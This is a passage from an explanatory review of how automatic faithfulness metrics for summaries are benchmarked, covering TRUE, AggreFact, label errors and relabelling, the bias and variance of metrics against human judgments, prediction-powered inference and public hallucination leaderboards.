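They also thought researchers had tested metrics on too few tasks, so they combined 11 existing datasets. Five contain summaries: SummEval, FRANK, the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues, and the two halves of QAGS. Three contain dialogue, two contain claims to check against evidence, and one contains paraphrases. They converted the human annotations into one label per text, faithful or unfaithful, and tested 12 metrics against these labels.

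Most metrics give a score, so the user has to choose a threshold below which a text counts as unfaithful. *TRUE* avoids that choice by reporting the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve plots the share of unfaithful texts flagged against the share of faithful texts wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. Suppose two unfaithful summaries score 0.2 and 0.6, and four faithful ones score 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9:

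| Flag scores below | Unfaithful summaries flagged | Faithful summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| 1.0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

The area under this curve is 0.875. If we pair each unfaithful summary with each faithful one, the unfaithful one scores lower in 7 out of 8 pairs, which gives the same number. A perfect metric gets 1 and random scores get about 0.5, no matter how rare errors are.

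The table shows some of the results, multiplied by 100. The average leaves out two datasets that overlap with SummaC's training data.

| Metric | SummEval | XSum (Maynez and colleagues) | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, XSum | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (entailment, whole text) | 80.5 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| SummaC (entailment, by sentence) | 81.7 | 71.3 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 81.4 |
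| Q² (question answering) | 78.8 | 68.7 | 83.5 | 70.9 | 80.7 |
| FactCC | 75.9 | 59.4 | 76.4 | 64.9 | 66.7 |
| Word overlap | 61.4 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 51.1 | 63.8 |
| Mean of ANLI, SummaC and Q² | 82.9 | 76.6 | 87.7 | 84.8 | 86.0 |

No other single metric averaged above 72.2. Combining the best three helped because they often failed on different texts.

However, testing on single summaries does not remove confounding. Errors are far more common in FRANK's XSum summaries than in its CNN/DailyMail ones. By a simple calculation, a metric that only detected which of these two sources a summary came from would score about 77 on all of FRANK. Word overlap scored 76 there, far above its scores on the other summary datasets.

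### AggreFact and LLM-AggreFact

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, suspected that metrics had improved mainly at catching the obvious errors of outdated systems. They combined nine datasets of labelled news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. Their measure was balanced accuracy:

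$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of unfaithful summaries flagged} + \text{share of faithful summaries accepted}\right)$$

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because errors are rare in some of the data. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026), which still uses AggreFact, reports that 89.8% of the summaries in its CNN/DailyMail test set are faithful. A metric that accepted every summary in that set would have an accuracy of 89.8% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

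As suspected, the metrics were less accurate on CNN/DailyMail summaries by the newest systems, such as BART and PEGASUS, than on those by the oldest. Balanced accuracy dropped by about 10 points on average, and that of QAFactEval, a question-answering metric, dropped from 80.3% to 61.6%. Results on XSum were more mixed.

The choice of threshold also affected the ranking of metrics. When Tang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each source dataset, a version of SummaC came first on the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, with 70.3%. With a single threshold for all the datasets, it scored 61.0% and came last among the five metrics not based on ChatGPT. The area under the curve doesn't reflect this problem because it is calculated across all thresholds, but anyone who uses a metric as a filter has to choose one.

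*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a successor, LLM-AggreFact, which started with ten datasets and later grew to eleven. It adds meeting summaries and answers to questions, most of them written by language models, and fixes the threshold at the midpoint of each metric's scale. The paper's own small fact-checking model averaged 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, and checking the whole test set cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. The benchmark's website, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, describes a later 7-billion-parameter version, Bespoke-MiniCheck, as the best performer, ahead of much larger models.

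Two metrics with similar balanced accuracy can make different errors. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared Bespoke-MiniCheck with GPT-4 Turbo on LLM-AggreFact, where their balanced accuracy averaged 77.4% and 76.2% respectively. On 5 of the 14 datasets, the two models agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. On one dataset of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck did nearly the reverse. Godbole and Jia therefore recommend reporting accuracy on supported and unsupported claims separately.

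The same models ranked systems better than these differences suggest. When human labels showed that one system was significantly better than another, no metric scored the worse one significantly higher. But most pairs were too close for the human labels to separate.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark's creators selected its texts. Bao and colleagues chose the articles in FaithBench because detectors disagreed about their summaries. None of the 12 detectors they tested on it reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported much higher scores on FaithBench with a new prompting method. GPT-4o scored 79.5%, up from 56% in the original test, and o3-mini-high scored 84.0%.

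### Treating labels as the truth

The main objection to these tests is that they treat each label as the truth, although annotators are least reliable on single summaries. Label errors limit balanced accuracy just as they limit correlations. Suppose 10% of summaries are unfaithful, and annotators catch 70% of those but wrongly flag 5% of the faithful ones. A perfect metric would then have a measured balanced accuracy of 79%, and one with a true balanced accuracy of 80% would score 67%.

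If errors of this kind are unrelated to the metrics' own mistakes, they pull every score towards 50% but leave the expected order of the metrics unchanged. The order can change when a metric makes the same mistakes as the annotators. In the example, a metric that copied all of the annotators' mistakes would score 100% and beat the perfect one. Zhang and colleagues point out that if annotators give high scores to summaries with one bad sentence among several good ones, a metric that does the same can rank first.

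Benchmarks built from older datasets can pass such mistakes on. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traced wrong labels in language-model benchmarks to the datasets they were copied from. When a model agrees with labels that are probably wrong, Land treats this as a possible sign that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark. AggreFact's creators found 100 summaries that two of their source datasets had labelled differently, and decided the labels themselves.

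### From ratings to yes or no

Converting ratings into yes-or-no labels hides how far the annotators agreed. *TRUE* counts a SummEval summary as faithful only if all three experts gave it a 5:

| Experts' ratings | Average | Label in *TRUE* |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | Faithful |
| 5, 5, 4 | 4.7 | Unfaithful |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | Unfaithful |

If one expert has a mild doubt and gives a summary a 4, the effect is the same as if three experts had rejected it outright. SummEval's experts rechecked only larger differences, so a single 4 would normally have been kept.

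Such a strict rule can produce many false labels. Suppose 5% of summaries are unfaithful and all three experts catch every one, but each expert independently gives 5% of the faithful summaries a score below 5. Requiring a 5 from all three experts would label 18.5% of summaries unfaithful, nearly three-quarters of them wrongly. A majority vote would label 5.7% unfaithful. *TRUE* uses majority votes for QAGS and FRANK, so "unfaithful" does not mean the same thing in all its datasets.

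Converting ratings to yes-or-no labels can also change which metric looks better. Laban and colleagues tested models on DialSummEval, a set of dialogue summaries that three annotators rated from 1 to 5. The language model PaLM2-Bison correlated at 0.57 with the average ratings, compared with 0.35 for SummaC. On the converted labels, SummaC did better, with a balanced accuracy of 62.7% against 55.6% for PaLM2-Bison.

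The models differed most on summaries with middling ratings. Among those rated around 3, PaLM2-Bison accepted 79% and GPT-4 accepted 25%, so the choice of cut-off near 3 largely determines which of the two looks right. Laban and colleagues blame the rating scale and prefer to have annotators answer yes or no directly. That removes the need to convert ratings into labels, but an annotator who is unsure still has to choose one, and the label won't record the uncertainty.

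### What happens after relabelling

Many of a metric's apparent mistakes are the annotators' mistakes. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 texts that *TRUE*'s three best metrics had all misclassified and found that 35 had the wrong label, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100 texts. Nahum and colleagues found that correcting the labels could raise language models' scores by up to 15%.

Higher scores for everyone would not matter much for choosing a metric, but corrections can also change the order. Seo and colleagues ranked nine models before and after they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous statements that they had found. They used macro F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms for each label and averages the two results. The table shows the four models that ranked highest at first:

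| Model | Original data (rank) | Corrected data (rank) | Ambiguous statements, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth. It scored highest of the nine models on the ambiguous statements, so its original rank came partly from matching annotators' choices where the right answer was unclear.

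The correction method probably exaggerated the change. The team rechecked a label only if at least one of four large language models had given a different one. It left those four out of the ranking, but o1 probably gives many of the same labels as they do, since two of them also come from OpenAI. This rechecking therefore gave o1 more chances to gain than MiniCheck.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, corrected *TRUE*'s labels for SummEval and for the CNN/DailyMail half of QAGS in a similar way. Two of the authors reviewed summaries on which the original label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree:

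| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS: GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| QAGS: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| SummEval: GPT-5 Mini | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
| SummEval: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

These are ordinary accuracies, so accepting every SummEval summary would have scored 81.6% on the original labels. The ranking of the two models did not change on either dataset, but Gemini's lead on QAGS grew from 1.7 points to 6.0, while GPT-5 Mini's lead on SummEval almost vanished. The SummEval figures are estimates, because the team reviewed only 100 of the 242 disputed summaries.

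The corrections raised the share of SummEval summaries labelled unfaithful from 18.4% to 20.5%. If stray 4s had produced most of the original "unfaithful" labels, that share should have fallen. But the reviewers saw both models' explanations before deciding, and where they could not agree, the models' verdicts counted as two of five votes. Atasoy and colleagues may therefore have moved the labels towards the models' judgements as well as towards the truth.

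Another option is to keep correcting a benchmark after its release. *DeepFact* (2026) does this for AI-written research reports by letting revisions update the labels before scoring. Experts' accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds of auditing. To correct summary labels fairly, reviewers would also need to check a random sample of undisputed labels, since people and models can make the same mistake.

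### Which test suits which use

A metric can be accurate enough to filter training data or rank systems but not to warn readers about individual summaries. Suppose a metric catches 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 20% of faithful ones, and a system makes errors in 5% of its summaries. Out of 1,000 summaries, the metric flags 40 unfaithful and 190 faithful ones. Readers would soon ignore warnings that are wrong about five times out of six. The metric works much better as a filter for training data, because only 10 of the 770 summaries it keeps are unfaithful. It could also rank systems correctly if it catches errors and raises false alarms at the same rates for all of them.

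But it would put this system's error rate at 23% instead of 5%. Godbole and Jia found the same conflict in real data. On one set of news summaries, Bespoke-MiniCheck's estimates of systems' error rates were off by 3.9 points on average. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy raised the average error to 14.8 points, and choosing one to match a known error rate lowered it to 1.9.

| Use | What to measure |
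|---|---|
| Choosing between systems | Pairwise accuracy on systems of similar quality |
| Choosing the best of several summaries of one document | How often a faithful summary outscores an unfaithful one of the same document |
| Blocking summaries or warning readers | Share of errors caught and share of flags that are right, at the threshold and error rate expected in use |
| Filtering training data | Share of errors among the summaries kept, and share of faithful summaries lost |
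| Reporting a system's error rate | Gap between the metric's estimate and the rate from human labels, for each system |

The human labels also need to suit how the metric will be used. One judgment per summary is usually enough to validate a metric for ranking systems, but validating a metric for blocking individual summaries takes several judgments per summary and a record of where annotators disagree.

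## Can automatic scores make up for scarce human judgments?

Automatic scores can only partly make up for scarce human judgments. A metric can score thousands of summaries with little effort, so its averages barely change from one sample to the next, but those averages may consistently rank the wrong system higher. A small set of human judgments can correct that bias. In tests on machine translation, however, adding a good metric usually reduced the human work by less than a fifth. Public leaderboards that rank language models for faithfulness mostly rely on automatic scores alone.

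### Noisy people and biased metrics

In the 2020 metrics contest at WMT, the human scores for one pair of translation systems contradicted most of the metrics. When annotators evaluated the pair again, their scores matched the metrics' order. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, explain how human scores can rank two systems less accurately than a metric does.

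If a system's true quality is the average score it would get from unlimited human judgments, the average of a small sample is an unbiased estimate of that quality, but it varies a lot between samples. An automatic metric's average varies little, but it measures something slightly different from what people judge. A team choosing between two systems mainly needs the estimates to rank them correctly.

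Suppose that system A is truly 2 points better than system B:

| Source of scores | Expected gap | Standard error | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small human study | 2 | 2.5 | 21% |
| Metric that understates A's lead by 1 point | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| Metric that understates A's lead by 3 points | −1 | 0.4 | 99.4% |

The first metric is biased but still far more reliable than the human study. The second is just as stable but almost always wrong, and scoring more texts would only make its errors more consistent.

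### Noise, bias and variance

Researchers can't observe a metric's true error rate, because they compare its order with human scores that also contain errors. Wei and Jia therefore split the chance that the two disagree about a pair of systems into three parts:

$$\text{disagreement} = c_0 N + B + c_1 V$$

- $N$ (noise) is the chance that the human scores put the pair in the wrong order.
- $B$ (bias) is 1 if the metric would get the order wrong even with unlimited texts, and 0 otherwise.
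- $V$ (variance) is the chance that a particular sample of texts reverses the metric's usual order.

The factor $c_1$ is 1 if the metric's usual order is right and −1 if it is wrong, since reversing a wrong order corrects it. The factor $c_0$ is $2q - 1$, where $q$ is the chance that the metric gives the right order.

For example, suppose the human scores are wrong 10% of the time, and a metric whose usual order is right departs from that order 5% of the time. Then $q$ is 0.95, $c_0$ is 0.9, and the disagreement is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0 + 0.05 = 14%. The metric is wrong in only 5% of samples, so most of the disagreement comes from errors in the human scores.

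Wei and Jia estimated the three parts by resampling two datasets 10,000 times. The first covers 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT contests between 2016 and 2019. The second is SummEval, which has 17 systems in their version and therefore 136 pairs. The table shows averages over all pairs, with the factors $c_0$ and $c_1$ already applied:

| Data | Scores | Disagreement | Noise | Bias | Variance |
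|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Human | 6.5% | 1.9% | 0% | 4.7% |
| Translation | BERTScore | 10.2% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Translation | BLEU | 14.1% | 0.8% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| SummEval | Human (experts) | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0% | 4.6% |
| SummEval | ROUGE-4 | 29.6% | −0.6% | 29.4% | 0.8% |
| SummEval | BERTScore | 33.0% | −0.4% | 33.8% | −0.4% |

The human rows show how often one simulated human study disagreed with another. On SummEval, two expert studies disagreed on about 7% of pairs, while ROUGE-4 (which counts shared four-word sequences) disagreed with the experts on about 30%. Almost all of ROUGE-4's disagreement came from bias, so running it on more summaries would hardly reduce it.

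### What a metric is worth in human judgments

With unlimited texts, BERTScore would order 8.6% of the translation pairs wrongly. A human study would need about 600 judgments per system to match that error rate, so a team that can collect fewer would, on average, order more pairs correctly by using BERTScore.

Better annotators would reduce the number of judgments needed, but it would still be large. Wei and Jia imagine a perfect annotator who gives each translation exactly the average score that people would give it. Because the quality of a system's translations varies, even this annotator would have to make about 300 judgments per system to match BERTScore. Detecting a 1-point gap on the 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 such judgments. The top five Chinese–English systems in the 2019 contest were less than 3 points apart.

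The advantage did not extend to summarisation. On SummEval, no metric's error was close to the experts' at any number of judgments. An appendix gives ROUGE's error as 22.1% instead of 29.4%, but even the lower figure is far above the experts'.

This doesn't settle how well metrics rank systems for faithfulness. Wei and Jia averaged the experts' scores for coherence, faithfulness, fluency and relevance, so a metric that ordered the systems perfectly by faithfulness could still disagree with their averages. They also tested general-purpose metrics. Faithfulness metrics may do better, as FactCC and DAE did in the study by Durmus and colleagues, where they ordered about 80% of SummEval pairs correctly by faithfulness.

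The human scores have zero bias in the table only because the analysis treats the average of the available annotators' scores as the truth. WMT's crowd workers and professional translators, however, can rank the same systems differently. The simulated SummEval studies also reuse the same three experts, so they omit the variation that new annotators would add. Both choices may make the human scores look better than they are.

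### Overconfident metrics

A stable metric can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. In *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) ran seven general-purpose metrics on about 11,000 summaries from each SummEval system. For every pair of systems, they checked whether a metric's verdict matched the experts' verdict, which was based on 100 summaries. The verdict could be that either system was significantly better or that there was no significant difference.

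For faithfulness, the metrics matched the experts' verdict on only 30% to 55% of pairs. On 9% to 30% of pairs, the system that the experts had found worse got significantly higher metric scores. On another 33% to 39%, the metric scores differed significantly but the experts had found no significant difference. Some of those differences may be real but too small for the experts to detect in 100 summaries. The reversals are harder to explain this way, since the experts' scores and the metric scores both showed a clear difference, but in opposite directions.

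### Correcting a metric with a small human sample

A team can use a metric's scores on a large sample without assuming that their average is accurate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares systems using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The metric scores every output, and people judge a random sample of them to measure and remove the metric's bias.

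Suppose systems A and B have both summarised 1,000 articles, and annotators have checked the summaries of 100 of them:

| Articles | A's lead in the human labels | A's lead in the metric's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 checked by annotators | 4 points | 10 points |
| 900 others | – | 7 points |

On the checked articles, the metric overstates A's lead by 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from the 7-point lead it gives A on the other articles leaves an estimated lead of 1 point.

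This calculation relies fully on the metric's scores. The general version gives them a weight $\lambda$. Let $d_j$ be the difference between the two systems' human scores on document $j$, and $f_j$ the difference between their metric scores. With $L$ documents that people have judged and $U$ that they have not, the estimated gap is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unjudged}} f_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{judged}} (d_j - \lambda f_j) = \bar d_L + \lambda\,(\bar f_U - \bar f_L)$$

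where the bars mark averages over the judged ($L$) and unjudged ($U$) documents. A weight of 1 gives 4 + (7 − 10) = 1 point, as before. A weight of 0.5 gives 2.5 points, and a weight of 0 ignores the metric and gives the human estimate of 4.

The second form shows why the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. If the team chooses the judged documents at random, A's average lead on the metric should be the same on both sets, however inaccurate the metric is, so the term in brackets is zero on average. In a single study, the term corrects for chance differences between the two sets. Here, the metric's scores suggest that the 100 checked articles happened to suit A, so the term lowers the estimate of A's lead.

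### How much annotation does this save?

Let $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the human and metric differences, and $\rho$ the correlation between them across documents. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{L} - \frac{2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_d\sigma_f}{L} + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{U}\right)$$

It is smallest when

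$$\lambda = \frac{U}{L+U}\cdot\frac{\rho\,\sigma_d}{\sigma_f}$$

and substituting this weight gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{L}\left(1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2\right)$$

Human judgments alone would give a variance of $\sigma_d^2/L$. If there are many more unjudged documents than judged ones, $U/(L+U)$ is close to 1 and the metric cuts the variance by a share $\rho^2$. The human-only variance is inversely proportional to the number of judged documents, so the metric also saves a share $\rho^2$ of the annotation:

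| Correlation $\rho$ | Annotation saved | Judged documents needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

Gao and colleagues average $\rho^2$ over all pairs of systems and call the result the prediction-powered saving ratio. On WMT data from 2022 and 2023, the best metric had a ratio of 16% for English–German, 9% for Chinese–English and 19% for English–Chinese. In their simulated studies, metrics with higher ratios generally saved more human judgments.

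The team has to estimate the best weight from the judged documents, which makes the standard test unreliable when the sample is very small. With only 20 documents, it gave false positives in up to 12% of simulations instead of the intended 5%, while a permutation test kept the rate close to 5%. Having people judge both systems on the same inputs is usually better, because using different inputs raised the variance by 11% on average for English–Chinese and by 167% for English–Russian.

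### Why single documents matter again

The number of human judgments saved depends on whether the metric and the annotators agree about individual documents, which a system-level correlation does not measure. A metric could have exactly the right average for each system while its scores for individual summaries varied at random around that average. It would rank the systems perfectly if used alone on enough documents, but combining it with human judgments would not reduce the number of judgments needed, because its scores don't help detect whether the judged documents happened to suit one system.

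A metric can also put two systems in the wrong order and still be useful. Suppose it gives system A 10 extra points on every document but otherwise matches the annotators exactly. It may rank A and B wrongly, but the differences between their scores on each document still correlate perfectly with the human differences, and a small sample of human judgments would be enough to correct for the extra points.

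Among real metrics, the one with the highest system-level correlation also isn't always the one that saves the most annotation. For Chinese–English, one version of the metric MetricX had a system-level correlation of 0.98 with the human scores, the highest of 31 metrics, but would save only 6% of the annotation. COMET-22 had a lower correlation, 0.94, but would save the most annotation, 9%.

Inconsistent annotators reduce the saving too. Suppose two systems are each unfaithful in 10% of their summaries, with errors on unrelated articles, and a metric flags 70% of the unfaithful summaries and 5% of the faithful ones. With perfect human labels, $\rho$ would be 0.61 and the metric would save 37% of the annotation. If the annotators made mistakes at the same rates as the metric, but independently of it, $\rho$ would be 0.37 and the saving would be 14%. The metric cannot predict the annotators'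 random mistakes, so the team still needs many judgments to average them out.

The method also does not correct errors that annotators share, because "unbiased" means that the estimate matches, on average, what these annotators would say about all the documents. Gao and colleagues do not model disagreement between annotators, and they tested the method only on translation.

The evidence from summarisation suggests that automatic scores only modestly reduce the number of human judgments needed. Deriu and colleagues combined human and automatic scores in a different way, by estimating how often a metric confuses wins, draws and losses. They collected human judgments in batches and stopped work on a pair of systems once the difference was clear. For relevance on SummEval, stopping early without any metric cut the number of judgments to 43% of the number in the full study. Adding one of the seven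 metrics cut it to between 39% and 42%. Even with a simulated metric much more accurate than the real ones, the study would have needed 38%.

### Public hallucination leaderboards

The best-known rankings of how faithfully language models summarise use far more documents than any human study. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations (unsupported statements), has run one since 2023. In late 2025 it replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some up to 32,000 tokens long, on subjects including law, medicine and finance.

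Each model is asked to summarise every article using only the information in it. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Models can refuse, so the leaderboard also reports how many articles each one summarised. The dataset is private. DEV.co, a third-party site, lists an update in May 2026 and the detector's version as HHEM-2.3.

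At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Several models known for stronger reasoning did worse. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%.

With 7,700 articles, the sampling error on a rate of 10% is only about 0.7 points either way, but this describes how precisely Vectara has measured HHEM's verdicts. Suppose both Gemini models were unfaithful in 3% of their summaries and HHEM caught 70% of those. Their published rates would still differ as they do if HHEM wrongly flagged 1.2% of one model's faithful summaries and 11.9% of the other's. Such a large difference in false-alarm rates may be unlikely, but only human labels for both models could rule it out, and Vectara's announcement doesn't report any.

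Vectara's prompt could also affect the rankings, because it forbids models to infer anything or use what they already know. In the VeriGray data, GPT-5 added background that the source didn't state or wrote ambiguous sentences more often than it contradicted the source or made things up. If HHEM flags added background, a model that explains more will rank lower, even if readers would find its additions accurate and useful.

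### What human checks do the leaderboards rest on?

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which Vectara staff wrote with university researchers, compares several detectors with human labels for individual summaries. It also describes two other leaderboards, Galileo's Hallucination Index, which uses GPT-4o as its only judge, and FACTS Grounding, which combines GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Using judges from three companies should reduce any preference for related models, but it does not remove mistakes that all three make.

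The table shows balanced accuracy when the detector judges a whole summary at once:

| Detector | AggreFact (newest systems) | RAGTruth | *TOFUEVAL* (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, used by the original Vectara leaderboard | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o with a FACTS Grounding prompt | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |

HHEM's FaithBench result is probably too low, because FaithBench used HHEM to help pick its difficult articles. The other three figures are also modest, but we can't tell from accuracy on single summaries whether the leaderboard's order is right.

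Vectara's second leaderboard uses FaithJudge, which has a language model judge each summary. It also gives the model other systems' summaries of the same article, with the errors that human annotators marked in them. With o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 81% of the clearly unfaithful FaithBench summaries and wrongly flagged 13% of the faithful ones.

These figures exclude the fifth of summaries whose worst passage annotators had labelled benign or questionable, which would also have to be scored for a leaderboard. FaithJudge flagged 40% of the benign group, which would penalise systems that often add harmless background.

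FaithJudge also works only on articles that people have already annotated. FaithBench has 75 of these, so a hallucination rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The leaderboard adds question answering and other tasks from RAGTruth, but these don't make its ranking of summarisers more precise.

### Language models as judges of systems

There seems to be less evidence that language-model judges rank summarisers correctly for faithfulness than there is about their accuracy on single summaries. Godbole and Jia's results are encouraging, but most of their pairs were too close to test a ranking. The comparison in the contest for summaries of doctor–patient conversations used no human scores.

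Translation offers a clearer test. The metrics that Gao and colleagues examined included GEMBA, a judge based on GPT-4. For 17 Japanese–English systems, GEMBA's average scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.87 with the human scores, so it ordered about 93% of system pairs the same way.

GEMBA was much worse at measuring how far apart systems were. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from its scores alone, the intervals contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. Adding a human sample to correct the bias raised this to nearly 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human judgments alone. An automatic judge can therefore rank systems well and still misestimate how much better one is than another.

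### Adding a human sample to a leaderboard

The same correction could work for a leaderboard of summarisers. For example, two models might each be unfaithful in about 10% of their summaries of 7,700 articles, and the detector from the earlier example catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of faithful summaries. If accurate annotators checked both models' summaries of 300 articles, the margin of error on the gap between the models' error rates would be 4.8 points using the human labels alone and 3.8 points using the detector as well. Annotators would have to check about 470 articles to get the same precision without the detector.

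Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,200 checked articles with the detector and 1,700 without it. The detector alone would give a margin of about 1 point, but that margin would not account for the detector's bias.
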